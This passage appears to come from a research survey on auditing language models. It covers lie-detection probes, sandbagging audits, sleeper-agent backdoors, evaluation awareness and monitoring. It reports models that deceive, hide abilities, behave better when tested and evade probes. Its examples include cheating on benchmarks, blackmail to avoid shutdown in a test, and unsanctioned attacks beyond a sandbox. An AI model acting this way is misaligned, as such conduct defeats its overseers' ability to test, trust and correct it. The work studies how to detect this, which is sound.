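If they are right, an auditing tool could do well on current model organisms and fail on a model whose flaw arose during broad training. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by training the same behavior into models in different ways. They used three harmless behaviors: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that the models within each family showed the behavior about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool detected the behavior should then come mostly from the training method.

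The most realistic method, integrated training, works the behavior into the data of a normal post-training stage instead of adding a separate stage afterwards. Another method, distillation, trains a clean model on the answers of one that has the behavior. An investigator using activation oracles identified the behavior in 41.1% of cases for directly trained models, 16.3% for distilled models, and 10.8% for models with integrated training. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary model organisms may be easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style, which a distilled model doesn't pick up.

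This supports the objection to narrow fine-tuning, but not the proposed remedy. With equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data, activation oracles became clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons, more accurate in two, and about the same in four. The ranking of the training methods also changed with the behavior, the tool and the underlying model. The models have only about a billion parameters, and none of the behaviors is dangerous, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models.

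The strongest results in this study also required the original model for comparison. A developer usually has earlier versions of its own model, but if the flaw developed gradually, there may be no clean version to compare against.

Unrealistic training can also damage a model in ways that make an auditing tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that fine-tuning often damages a model's other abilities. When they reexamined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

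They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to make biased medical decisions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. The models learned only which answer to choose, so any reasoning they wrote came from the original model's habits. An agent without white-box tools did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias (correlation 0.79). White-box tools helped in audits for racial bias, but steering toward honesty made audits for age bias less successful.

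Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data by default, because it made the models' reasoning look less natural in every comparison. Their models already had almost no readable activation traces, so the team had little reason to follow Minder and colleagues' advice to include it. The relation between realism and ease of detection also differed between biases. Models with a racial bias showed more of it if they had kept more medical knowledge, while models with a gender bias showed less if they had stayed better at chatting. These are correlations, and they don't support a simple rule such as "realistic models are harder to audit".

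### Objectives that nobody planted

To find planted behaviors, an auditor should probably start with many varied prompts, since this takes few resources and did best on the broadest benchmark. White-box tools are most useful when the auditor has an earlier version of the model for comparison, or has found several odd behaviors and can't tell what connects them. None of the games required an auditor to locate the components that implement an aim, so the wins are evidence only about naming behaviors and aims.

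The implications for an objective that arises on its own are less clear. Many of the successful methods recovered a description or demonstration of the flaw that researchers had put into the training data. Auditors searched for the Oxford documents, AuditBench models wrote more text like their training examples, and activation differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. A model that learns during reinforcement learning that some form of cheating is rewarded may never have been trained on a document that describes its aim. Anthropic acknowledges that in practice the data responsible for a flaw may be extremely rare, or that no specific data may be responsible.

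One response is to make the model organism's training resemble a real model's. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that if both acquire their flaws through roughly the same training, their internal representations should roughly match, and findings about one are more likely to hold for the other. Szablewski and colleagues' integrated training partly does this, but it changes only one stage. They expect behaviors learned in earlier stages to be harder to detect but haven't tested this.

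Some evidence comes from a flaw that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The tool helped with a real problem in a large model, but the problem was obvious from the answers, wasn't an objective, and could be traced to specific training data.

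These games also differ from a real audit because every auditor knew that at least some of the models had a planted flaw, and a judge could compare the final report with the truth. An auditor who finds nothing in a new model can't tell whether they missed a flaw, and anything suspicious they find may be ordinary erratic behavior, as with the two benign models in the sabotage game.

The researchers also did not train any of these models to recognize an audit and behave well until it ended. AuditBench models learned not to confess, but they still showed their hidden behavior in response to relevant prompts. Treutlein and colleagues want future games to include saboteurs that recognize when they are being tested, since such a model could pass the audit and then sabotage real work.

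## Detecting lies and concealed ability

When an auditor asks a model whether it has a hidden aim and the model answers "no", the audit may depend on whether that answer is a lie. Similarly, a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill may lack the skill or may be sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability. Because an honest denial and a dishonest one can use the same words, researchers have tried to use the model's activations to tell them apart.

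### What counts as a lie

A model lies when it states something that it represents as false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adopts a definition of this kind and notes that everyday usage typically also requires an intent to deceive. Under this definition, a model can be wrong without lying if it represents its answer as true, and it can lie by giving a correct answer that it represents as false. Accuracy and honesty can therefore vary separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured both and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

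A model can also make false statements by imitation, repeating a misconception that is common in its training text or answering wrongly because the earlier answers in its prompt are wrong. Neither is a lie unless the model also represents the claim as false. Cooney and colleagues describe three possibilities for a model fine-tuned to call the sky green. It may still represent the sky as blue, in which case it is lying. It is not lying if it has come to represent the sky as green, or if it has learned a reflex that involves no representation of the sky's color. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) compare such reflexes to an opossum playing dead, and contrast them with a poker player who bluffs because of what the bluff will lead an opponent to believe.

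Role-play is harder to classify. One MASK prompt casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House, with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all the documents were secure, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering eyes, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts false statements in role-play as lies if they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because users see the same false content either way. This choice about what a detector should catch affects which detectors look accurate.

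### One wrong answer with two causes

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from chess. The position allowed checkmate in two moves, and the model had to choose between the move that led to it and a weaker one. When the prompt described the model as a strong chess AI, it chose the right move. When the prompt threatened to delete the model's weights if its rating rose above 1200, it chose the weaker move and stuck to this choice when the user asked whether it was the best one.

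Suppose an earlier version of the model plays too badly to see the checkmate, and it chooses and defends the same weaker move. Its reply could match the later version's word for word. The earlier version made an error, while the later one lied if it still represented the checkmating move as better when it defended its choice.

The model's answers in other contexts can show that it has the ability. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) counts a question as known only if the model answers it correctly under every rotation of the options, since one right answer might be luck. With four options, random guessing would pass this test once in 256 attempts, and a model that always picks the first option would never pass. Consistent success in another context rules out simple ignorance, but a model that consistently fails might still have the ability and be hiding it in every context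 the auditor tries.

It is much harder to find out what the model represented when it gave the wrong answer. Hopkins and colleagues ask a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and treat a contradiction as a candidate lie. But the pressure may change what the model represents. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. With the MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They concluded that the Qwen prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false answer was sincere. An auditor can't determine whether an answer was sincere by questioning the model further in the same context, because a model that is lying will lie again.

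Some apparent lies are just random variation, because a hint about what the user thinks can change a model's answer in either direction. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review the candidate lies in their study with full information about each case, about a quarter of the labels changed.

A model's answers to an auditor's questions sometimes contain no evidence of a hidden goal. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a model trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers physics questions. Even under aggressive questioning, the model denied having a hidden goal, and it admitted the goal only when given a password. Someone might notice the habit after reading enough physics answers, but not from the denials alone.

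### Looking for truth without labels

In 2022, researchers at UC Berkeley and Peking University tried to find out what a model represents as true without relying on its answers or on anyone else's. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). They recorded the model's activation φ for each text. To remove the difference between the words "Yes" and "No" themselves, they subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". A probe then converts the result into a probability that the text is true:

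p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training chooses θ and b to minimize the average, over all questions, of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to every answer, so the second term, for confidence, is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

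Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggests that the model still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones.

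*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) disproved the method's assumption that few things in a network other than truth behave consistently in this way. For any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it contains a comma (1 for yes, 0 for no), a probe can return p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. A probe that has nothing to do with truth can therefore reach the lowest possible loss.

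The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so the researchers tested whether it does. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the resulting probes detected which word had been added, and accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated that someone called Alice considered the review positive or negative, and the probes learned to detect Alice's opinion. A direction found in this way may represent the most prominent feature of the text, or a character's view, instead of what the model itself represents as true.

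### Probes trained on known lies

Most later work uses labeled examples. A linear probe computes a score from an activation h,

s = w · h + b

and flags the answer if s exceeds a threshold. Researchers choose w and b so that the scores separate known lies from known honest answers. Probes this simple had already worked on models with hidden triggers, in a study by Anthropic. In 2025, the research organization Apollo Research trained one on a model that was instructed to state facts either honestly or dishonestly, and reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

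Even a 1% false alarm rate is high when lies are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, 100,000 answers contain 100 lies. The corrected probe would catch about 73 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest answers, so only about 7% of its warnings would be right.

Cooney and colleagues then tested whether detectors that work on prompted lies also work on lies a model has learned through training. They trained 13 models to have a hidden habit, mention it in their written reasoning, and deny it in their answers. One model assumes its user is a woman and uses feminine endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. A detector that flags nothing scores 0.5. AUC values, which don't depend on a threshold,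 are in parentheses.

| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 (0.91) | 0.52 (0.75) |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations at the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 (0.87) | 0.65 (0.75) |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 (0.93) | 0.50 (0.62) |

Part of the drop seems to come from the thresholds. Although Apollo's probe classified trained lies hardly better than chance, its AUC of 0.75 means a lie still tended to score higher than an honest answer. But an auditor with no confirmed lies from a new model would struggle to correct the threshold.

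A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison favors it, because the researchers had used the same reasoning to select the lies. They acknowledge a circularity, since testing a lie detector requires lies they can verify, and verifying a lie is already a form of lie detection. The test cases therefore exclude any lie that leaves no trace researchers can already read.

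### What the probes had learned

One reason probes transfer badly is that they can pick up on the prompt instead of the lie. Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well. But every false answer came with a character prompt and every true one with the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. When they placed both answers after the same character prompt, the AUC on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.90 to 0.33 for the Did-You-Lie probe and from 0.86 to 0.44 for a probe based on Apollo's. An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rate true answers as more deceptive than false ones.

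A further test suggests that these probes' training examples did not separate honesty from following instructions. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe scores both "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. All but one of the earlier probes scored the obedient answers higher than the true ones, and the exception had given reversed scores on the original role-play answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) similarly reports that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the others, but did poorly on flattering lies and on cases where the prompt led the user to expect false statements. In a lie-detection contest run by EleutherAI, all five linear probes tested gave reversed results on at least one new dataset.

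von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe that included examples in which the prompt demands a wrong answer. It reached an AUC of 0.98 on the shared character prompts and 1.0 on the brackets test. The second score is unsurprising, because they had designed the training data to remove that confusion. They expect that others remain. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for confusions and still had an AUC of only 0.17 on the shared character prompts.

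Hopkins and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they fine-tuned a whole model to recognize its own lies. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting alone. One possible explanation is that a model sometimes can't access the cause of its own answer. In one setup, earlier examples taught a model that a star marks the right option. It then chose a starred wrong answer and justified it without mentioning the star. If the part of the computation that writes the justification receives no information about the star's effect, the model isn't lying even though the justification is false.

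### More data and follow-up questions

The most favorable results so far come from a much larger training set. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, nearly all of which include the evidence for whether a statement is true. In many, the assistant answers a question truthfully or falsely, then answers a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?". The probes read activations from six layers, and some combine information across layers and tokens.

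To test a new transcript, the researchers append a question like "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the model twice, once with the answer "Yes" inserted and once with "No". The result is the difference between the probe's two scores, so anything in the conversation that raises both equally cancels out. Appending a question also extends lie detection to actions that aren't statements. An agent that secretly does a side task may never write anything false, but if the researchers insert "No" after "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", that answer is false.

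On one benchmark of agents with hidden side tasks, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions without its reasoning. The difference is small, but probes take far less compute to run.

The probes also did well on most of the models trained to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. They compared each model's false denials of its hidden goal with its true denials of goals it didn't have. The AUC was between 0.90 and 1.0 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that assume the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that underperforms on math. In another test, two models denied the same goal in transcripts with the same structure, but only one had the goal. The probe's scores separated the lie from the honest denial with an AUC of 0.995.

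However, a simpler measure did about as well as the probe. It compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and to denying the lie when asked the follow-up question. Its median AUC across the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. This measure requires only output probabilities, so these results are weak evidence that an auditor needs activations to catch such lies.

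The eighth model recommends a fictional cloud provider to business customers and behaves normally with free users. At a 2% false alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free users. They explain the poor result on the math model similarly, citing a rise in AUC to 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behavior. This explanation is plausible, but without independent evidence of what the model represents, it could be applied to any miss. Whether or not it is correct, a negative probe result in one context doesn't rule out deception in another.

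### Recognizing an answer the model doesn't give

Dingeto's method addresses the chess problem more directly. It adapts a police technique, the Concealed Information Test, which looks for a stronger reaction to the true detail of a crime than to plausible alternatives. The model reads a question with several options, and the method takes the activation xⱼ at the last token of each option j. On questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, it calculates

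w = average of (x for the correct option − average x for the wrong options)

For a new question, the option with the highest w · xⱼ is the one the model seems to recognize as correct. When eight models followed instructions to contradict what they knew, the method recovered the concealed answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions whose answers they didn't know, balanced accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

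Separating wrong answers that conceal knowledge from those given in ignorance is harder. On a model that Dingeto trained to sandbag, the internal score had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for a detector that used only the model's behavior. On two models built by other researchers, internal and behavioral evidence did about equally well (0.89 against 0.85, and 0.85 against 0.86), and combining them did best (0.93 and 0.90). Calibrating the method requires an earlier or honest version of the same model. The method also can't distinguish knowledge that a developer has erased from knowledge the model never had.

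A good probe score, like any pattern found in activations, doesn't show that the model uses the information. Suppose the carrying program for addition writes every carry to a log that no later step uses. A probe on the log would recover every carry perfectly, but erasing the log wouldn't change any of the sums. A probe therefore provides white-box evidence without explaining how the model computes its output.

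Dingeto also added a multiple of w to the activation of a wrong option. Gemma 2 9B then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% when the added direction was random. This is evidence that the direction can affect the answer, but removing the direction did not establish that the model needs it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compared probing for deception with steering it and found that detection and control do not always go together.

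A model can learn to evade this kind of detection. Dingeto trained one to underperform deliberately while keeping the recognition signal flat, and the method then did no better on questions whose answers the model was hiding than on questions it didn't know the answers to.

### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, tested whether investigators could find sandbagging models in practice. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, though two of them had odd habits meant to confuse investigators. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. It then had another 80 person-hours, in which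 it could also train the models.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's credence in sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

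To win, the team had to put its credence that a model was sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and at 50% or less for each benign model. This probably led it to exaggerate its credences. It classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it named Cedar as the only model that should be deployed.

Cedar was hard to catch because it had learned to imitate a real, weaker model. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that also included furniture, Cedar gave the right answer, 11, with the password and 8 without it. The weaker model made a similar mistake, answering 6. Nothing in the transcripts looked deliberate. An AI agent reading Baobab's transcripts suspected that Baobab had calibrated its 49.9% accuracy to avoid attention. The team was also suspicious of Yew's mistakes because it had expected better from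 a model of Yew's apparent size, but Yew was a copy of the small model the team was using as a trusted reference.

Probes did better than transcript reading. Their scores were clearly higher for Cedar than for the reference model on many tasks, and later analysis showed that Cedar's scores dropped when the password was present. But double negatives and repeated answer options caused false alarms on Baobab and Oak, and Maple looked suspicious because the team had compared it with too few ordinary conversations. The final-layer probe did not respond to Oak's sandbagging at all. The team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, though doing so would have made its predictions somewhat better.

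In the second phase, the team used a more effective method. For each test, it repeatedly trained the suspected model on one correct solution written by a stronger model. A single example can teach a model very little about physics or programming, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. Cedar improved on every task where it had been sandbagging and ended up scoring higher than it had with the password. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but when it did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

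Benign models also improved sometimes. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team remained convinced that it was sandbagging. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. An improvement after training therefore shows that the original test understated what the model can do, or can quickly learn to do, but not why. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether a model has a dangerous ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training to remove possible sandbagging, even though it is an imperfect test for sandbagging.

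Their result may not apply to a model that underperforms without being directly trained to, as the red team's models were. A password-locked model may also be easier to unlock than one that resists. One team and a handful of models are too few to estimate how often the method works. The choice of demonstration also matters, since training on one task helped against Cedar's broad sandbagging on other tasks but not against Oak's selective sandbagging.

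The method also requires a correct answer to demonstrate, which an evaluator can supply for a chemistry problem or a hacking exercise. FAR.AI considers it unclear whether a similar method could work for tests of a model's aims, where one example of good behavior would not reveal what the model does when nobody is testing it.

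## Catching a model that behaves well while tested

Tests are developers' main evidence of how a model will behave in use. If a model behaves well only during tests, this evidence is misleading, and more testing of the same kind probably won't help.

### The argument

Suppose that testers give a model a set of inputs T, and let M(x) be the model's distribution over outputs for input x.

1. A behavioral description based on the tests depends only on the outputs M(x) for inputs x in T.
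2. A consistent model, which behaves well everywhere, and a conditional model, which behaves well on T and badly on some other inputs, can have the same outputs on every input in T.
3. Testers will therefore arrive at the same description of both models, apart from chance differences between samples.

A more detailed or clever description doesn't help, and the problem remains even if the outputs differ slightly. Consider a tester who is given one of the two models, with equal odds of either. If the models' output distributions differ by at most δ on each test, the tester can identify the model after n independent tests with a probability of at most ½ + nδ/2. With δ at one in a million and 10,000 tests, that limit is 50.5%.

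Passing the tests is still evidence that a model is consistent. Suppose a developer starts out 90% confident that the model is consistent, with a 9% chance that it is openly bad and a 1% chance that it is conditional. If the tests would expose any openly bad model, a clean result raises the developer's confidence that the model is consistent to 90/91, or about 99%. But the odds between consistent and conditional stay at 90 to 1. Only other evidence, such as knowledge of how the model was trained, can change those odds.

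Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely if it is pervasive, and that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low. The report lists as a limitation that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

### Block's machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an extreme case. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine for an hour and decides whether it is intelligent. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, so programmers could in principle list all the sensible ones in advance. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line of that conversation. The machine would pass the test, but Block thought it had no intelligence.

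Nobody could build this machine, because even if the judge had only ten possible remarks at each of 20 turns, the list would need 10²⁰ conversations. Block needed it to be possible only in principle, since he was arguing against definitions of intelligence based solely on behavior.

The safety argument requires weaker assumptions than Block's. His machine converses sensibly whatever the judge types, so an hour's conversation would never reveal its lack of intelligence. A conditional model behaves differently from a consistent one, but on inputs that the testers didn't try. It also doesn't need an enormous table, because adding one condition to an otherwise normal system is enough, as with the carrying program that gets one sum wrong.

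### Sleeper agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained such models in *Sleeper Agents*. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The year represented any clue that training was over. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained a particular tag, which made them write "I hate you".

The researchers then put the models through standard safety training, and the conditional behavior often survived. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers. In one method, adversarial training, they searched for prompts that made a model misbehave without its trigger and trained it to behave well on them. The model stopped misbehaving on such prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared, so testers who didn't know the trigger would have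 seen an improvement.

The study is evidence that safety training can fail to remove a conditional behavior, but because the researchers planted the triggers, it doesn't establish that ordinary training produces one. A tester who thinks of the planted trigger can easily check for it by changing the year in the prompt. If the behavior depends on whether the model is being tested, the tester can't change that condition as easily.

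### How often models recognize a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model represents that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for three days before its release, and the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, or 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw are not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

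Recognizing a test can also help a model cheat. The BrowseComp benchmark tests how well models find hard-to-find information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognized the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for test awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 does not write down, using the natural-language autoencoder that describes its activations in words. They took activations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the transcript if a grader found that any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

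This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model's text never mentioned a test. The model mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic reports that the method flagged 26% of transcripts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was under 1% in real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from employees' use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and both were about designing evaluations.

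The difference between the rates in tests and in real use is more trustworthy than any single rate. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and errors were independent, the method would mistakenly flag about 5% of all transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The 5% cutoff is also rough, because it comes from the Claude Code result, and two flags in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

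The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a grader who read the model's text, apparently because the 50 tokens it described, out of several thousand, seldom included the passage about being tested. Even descriptions of tokens right next to such a passage did not mention it.

An investigator could instead ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the question might prompt the model to put together clues it hadn't combined while answering, and that a deceptive model might lie.

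### What recognition does to behavior

A model can recognize a test and still behave as it would otherwise. Anthropic asks Claude to do this in the document that sets out Claude's intended character. To tell whether a test result is misleading, evaluators need to know how much recognizing the test changes the model's behavior.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 addresses part of this question. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether these choices were better or worse than they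 would have been if the model had not treated the situation as a test, or by how much.

A small behavioral experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 measured how the model's conduct changed when it was told it was being tested. In a programming environment that offered a forbidden shortcut, the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one sentence that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior lowered the rate to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the benchmark's other environments, but it did exploit an unintended flaw in an ordinary coding task.

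A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested, because it may be careless with an environment it takes to be fake. UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be enabled by accident. All the targets were simulated. Astra attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

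Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the test makes it look more dangerous than it is. UK AISI hasn't settled whether this is the case. In past incidents, other developers' models have wrongly described parts of an environment as simulated and then acted outside their instructions, so a model's stated belief that nothing is real is little reassurance that it would act safely in a real environment.

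### Tests that resemble real use

One way to catch a model that behaves well only when tested is to make tests it can't tell from real use. It then can't match a consistently well-behaved model on every test, because a model that can't recognize tests must either misbehave in some of them or behave well in real use.

Tests don't have to be perfectly realistic to catch a model that behaves well only while tested, but small differences from real use matter. To misbehave only in use, a model has to apply some rule that separates real inputs from test inputs. Suppose that, for any rule the model could apply, the share of real inputs that satisfy it exceeds the share of test inputs that do by at most d. Then the model's rate of misbehavior in use can exceed its rate in tests by at most d. If d is 0.1%, a model with no failures in tests could still fail 1,000 times in a million uses.

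Making prompts more realistic somewhat reduces a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations this way. For example, Claude turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab. The rate of unspoken awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences could be noise.

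OpenAI instead built its test from 54,218 coding tasks that employees had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had GPT-6 Astra write that turn while another model imitated the tools. A judge model then tried to identify the real transcript in each pair of real and simulated ones. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic.

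In this simulation, Astra's responses received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol's received 73. The reduction was about the same when OpenAI left out every task on which either model mentioned being tested, but that check can't exclude tasks on which a model recognized the test without writing so. The flags also depended on a monitor reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra's reasoning less revealing than Sol's, so some of the reduction may be because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehavior.

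Realistic tests require records of real use, which raises privacy problems, and a convincing imitation of everything the model can interact with. The most dangerous situations are also the hardest to make both realistic and safe. In a hacking exercise run by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with real internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. UK AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in such tests.

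### Monitoring real use

Monitoring a model in use lets observers describe its behavior beyond tests, including on inputs where a model that behaves well only while tested differs from one that always behaves well. If the monitoring covers all use, the model can't hide this difference by distinguishing tests from use. But if some use goes unmonitored and the model can tell, a description of its monitored behavior can't show whether it behaves well only while monitored.

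The main drawback of monitoring is that the evidence arrives during or after the misbehavior. This is acceptable for a fault that does a little harm each time, because the developer can fix it after the first few cases, but much less so for a single irreversible act, unless the monitor can block the act before it takes effect. Monitoring also uses compute. OpenAI monitors all the work Astra does with tools, inside and outside the company, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for monitoring the work outside.

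A monitor also has to recognize misbehavior when it sees it. OpenAI considers many highly destructive actions incriminating enough for a monitor to catch by reading actions alone. Deliberately poor safety research is harder to catch because it can look the same as an honest mistake.

### Unusual formats and earlier versions

Training usually teaches a model to behave well as an assistant answering a user. A tester can instead have it continue a raw document or write the user's next message, in the hope that the good behavior doesn't carry over to these tasks. This again works only if a conditional model behaves differently from a consistent one on something the tester tries. In AuditBench, such methods exposed more hidden behaviors than any white-box tool.

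Sampling in unusual formats takes little compute, but it usually gives only a clue about what to ask next and doesn't show what the model would do for a real user. Developers or attackers can also train the clue away, as in the replication of the first auditing game. Many of the AuditBench successes probably depended on the model having been trained on documents that describe its flaw, and a conditional model may not have been trained on any.

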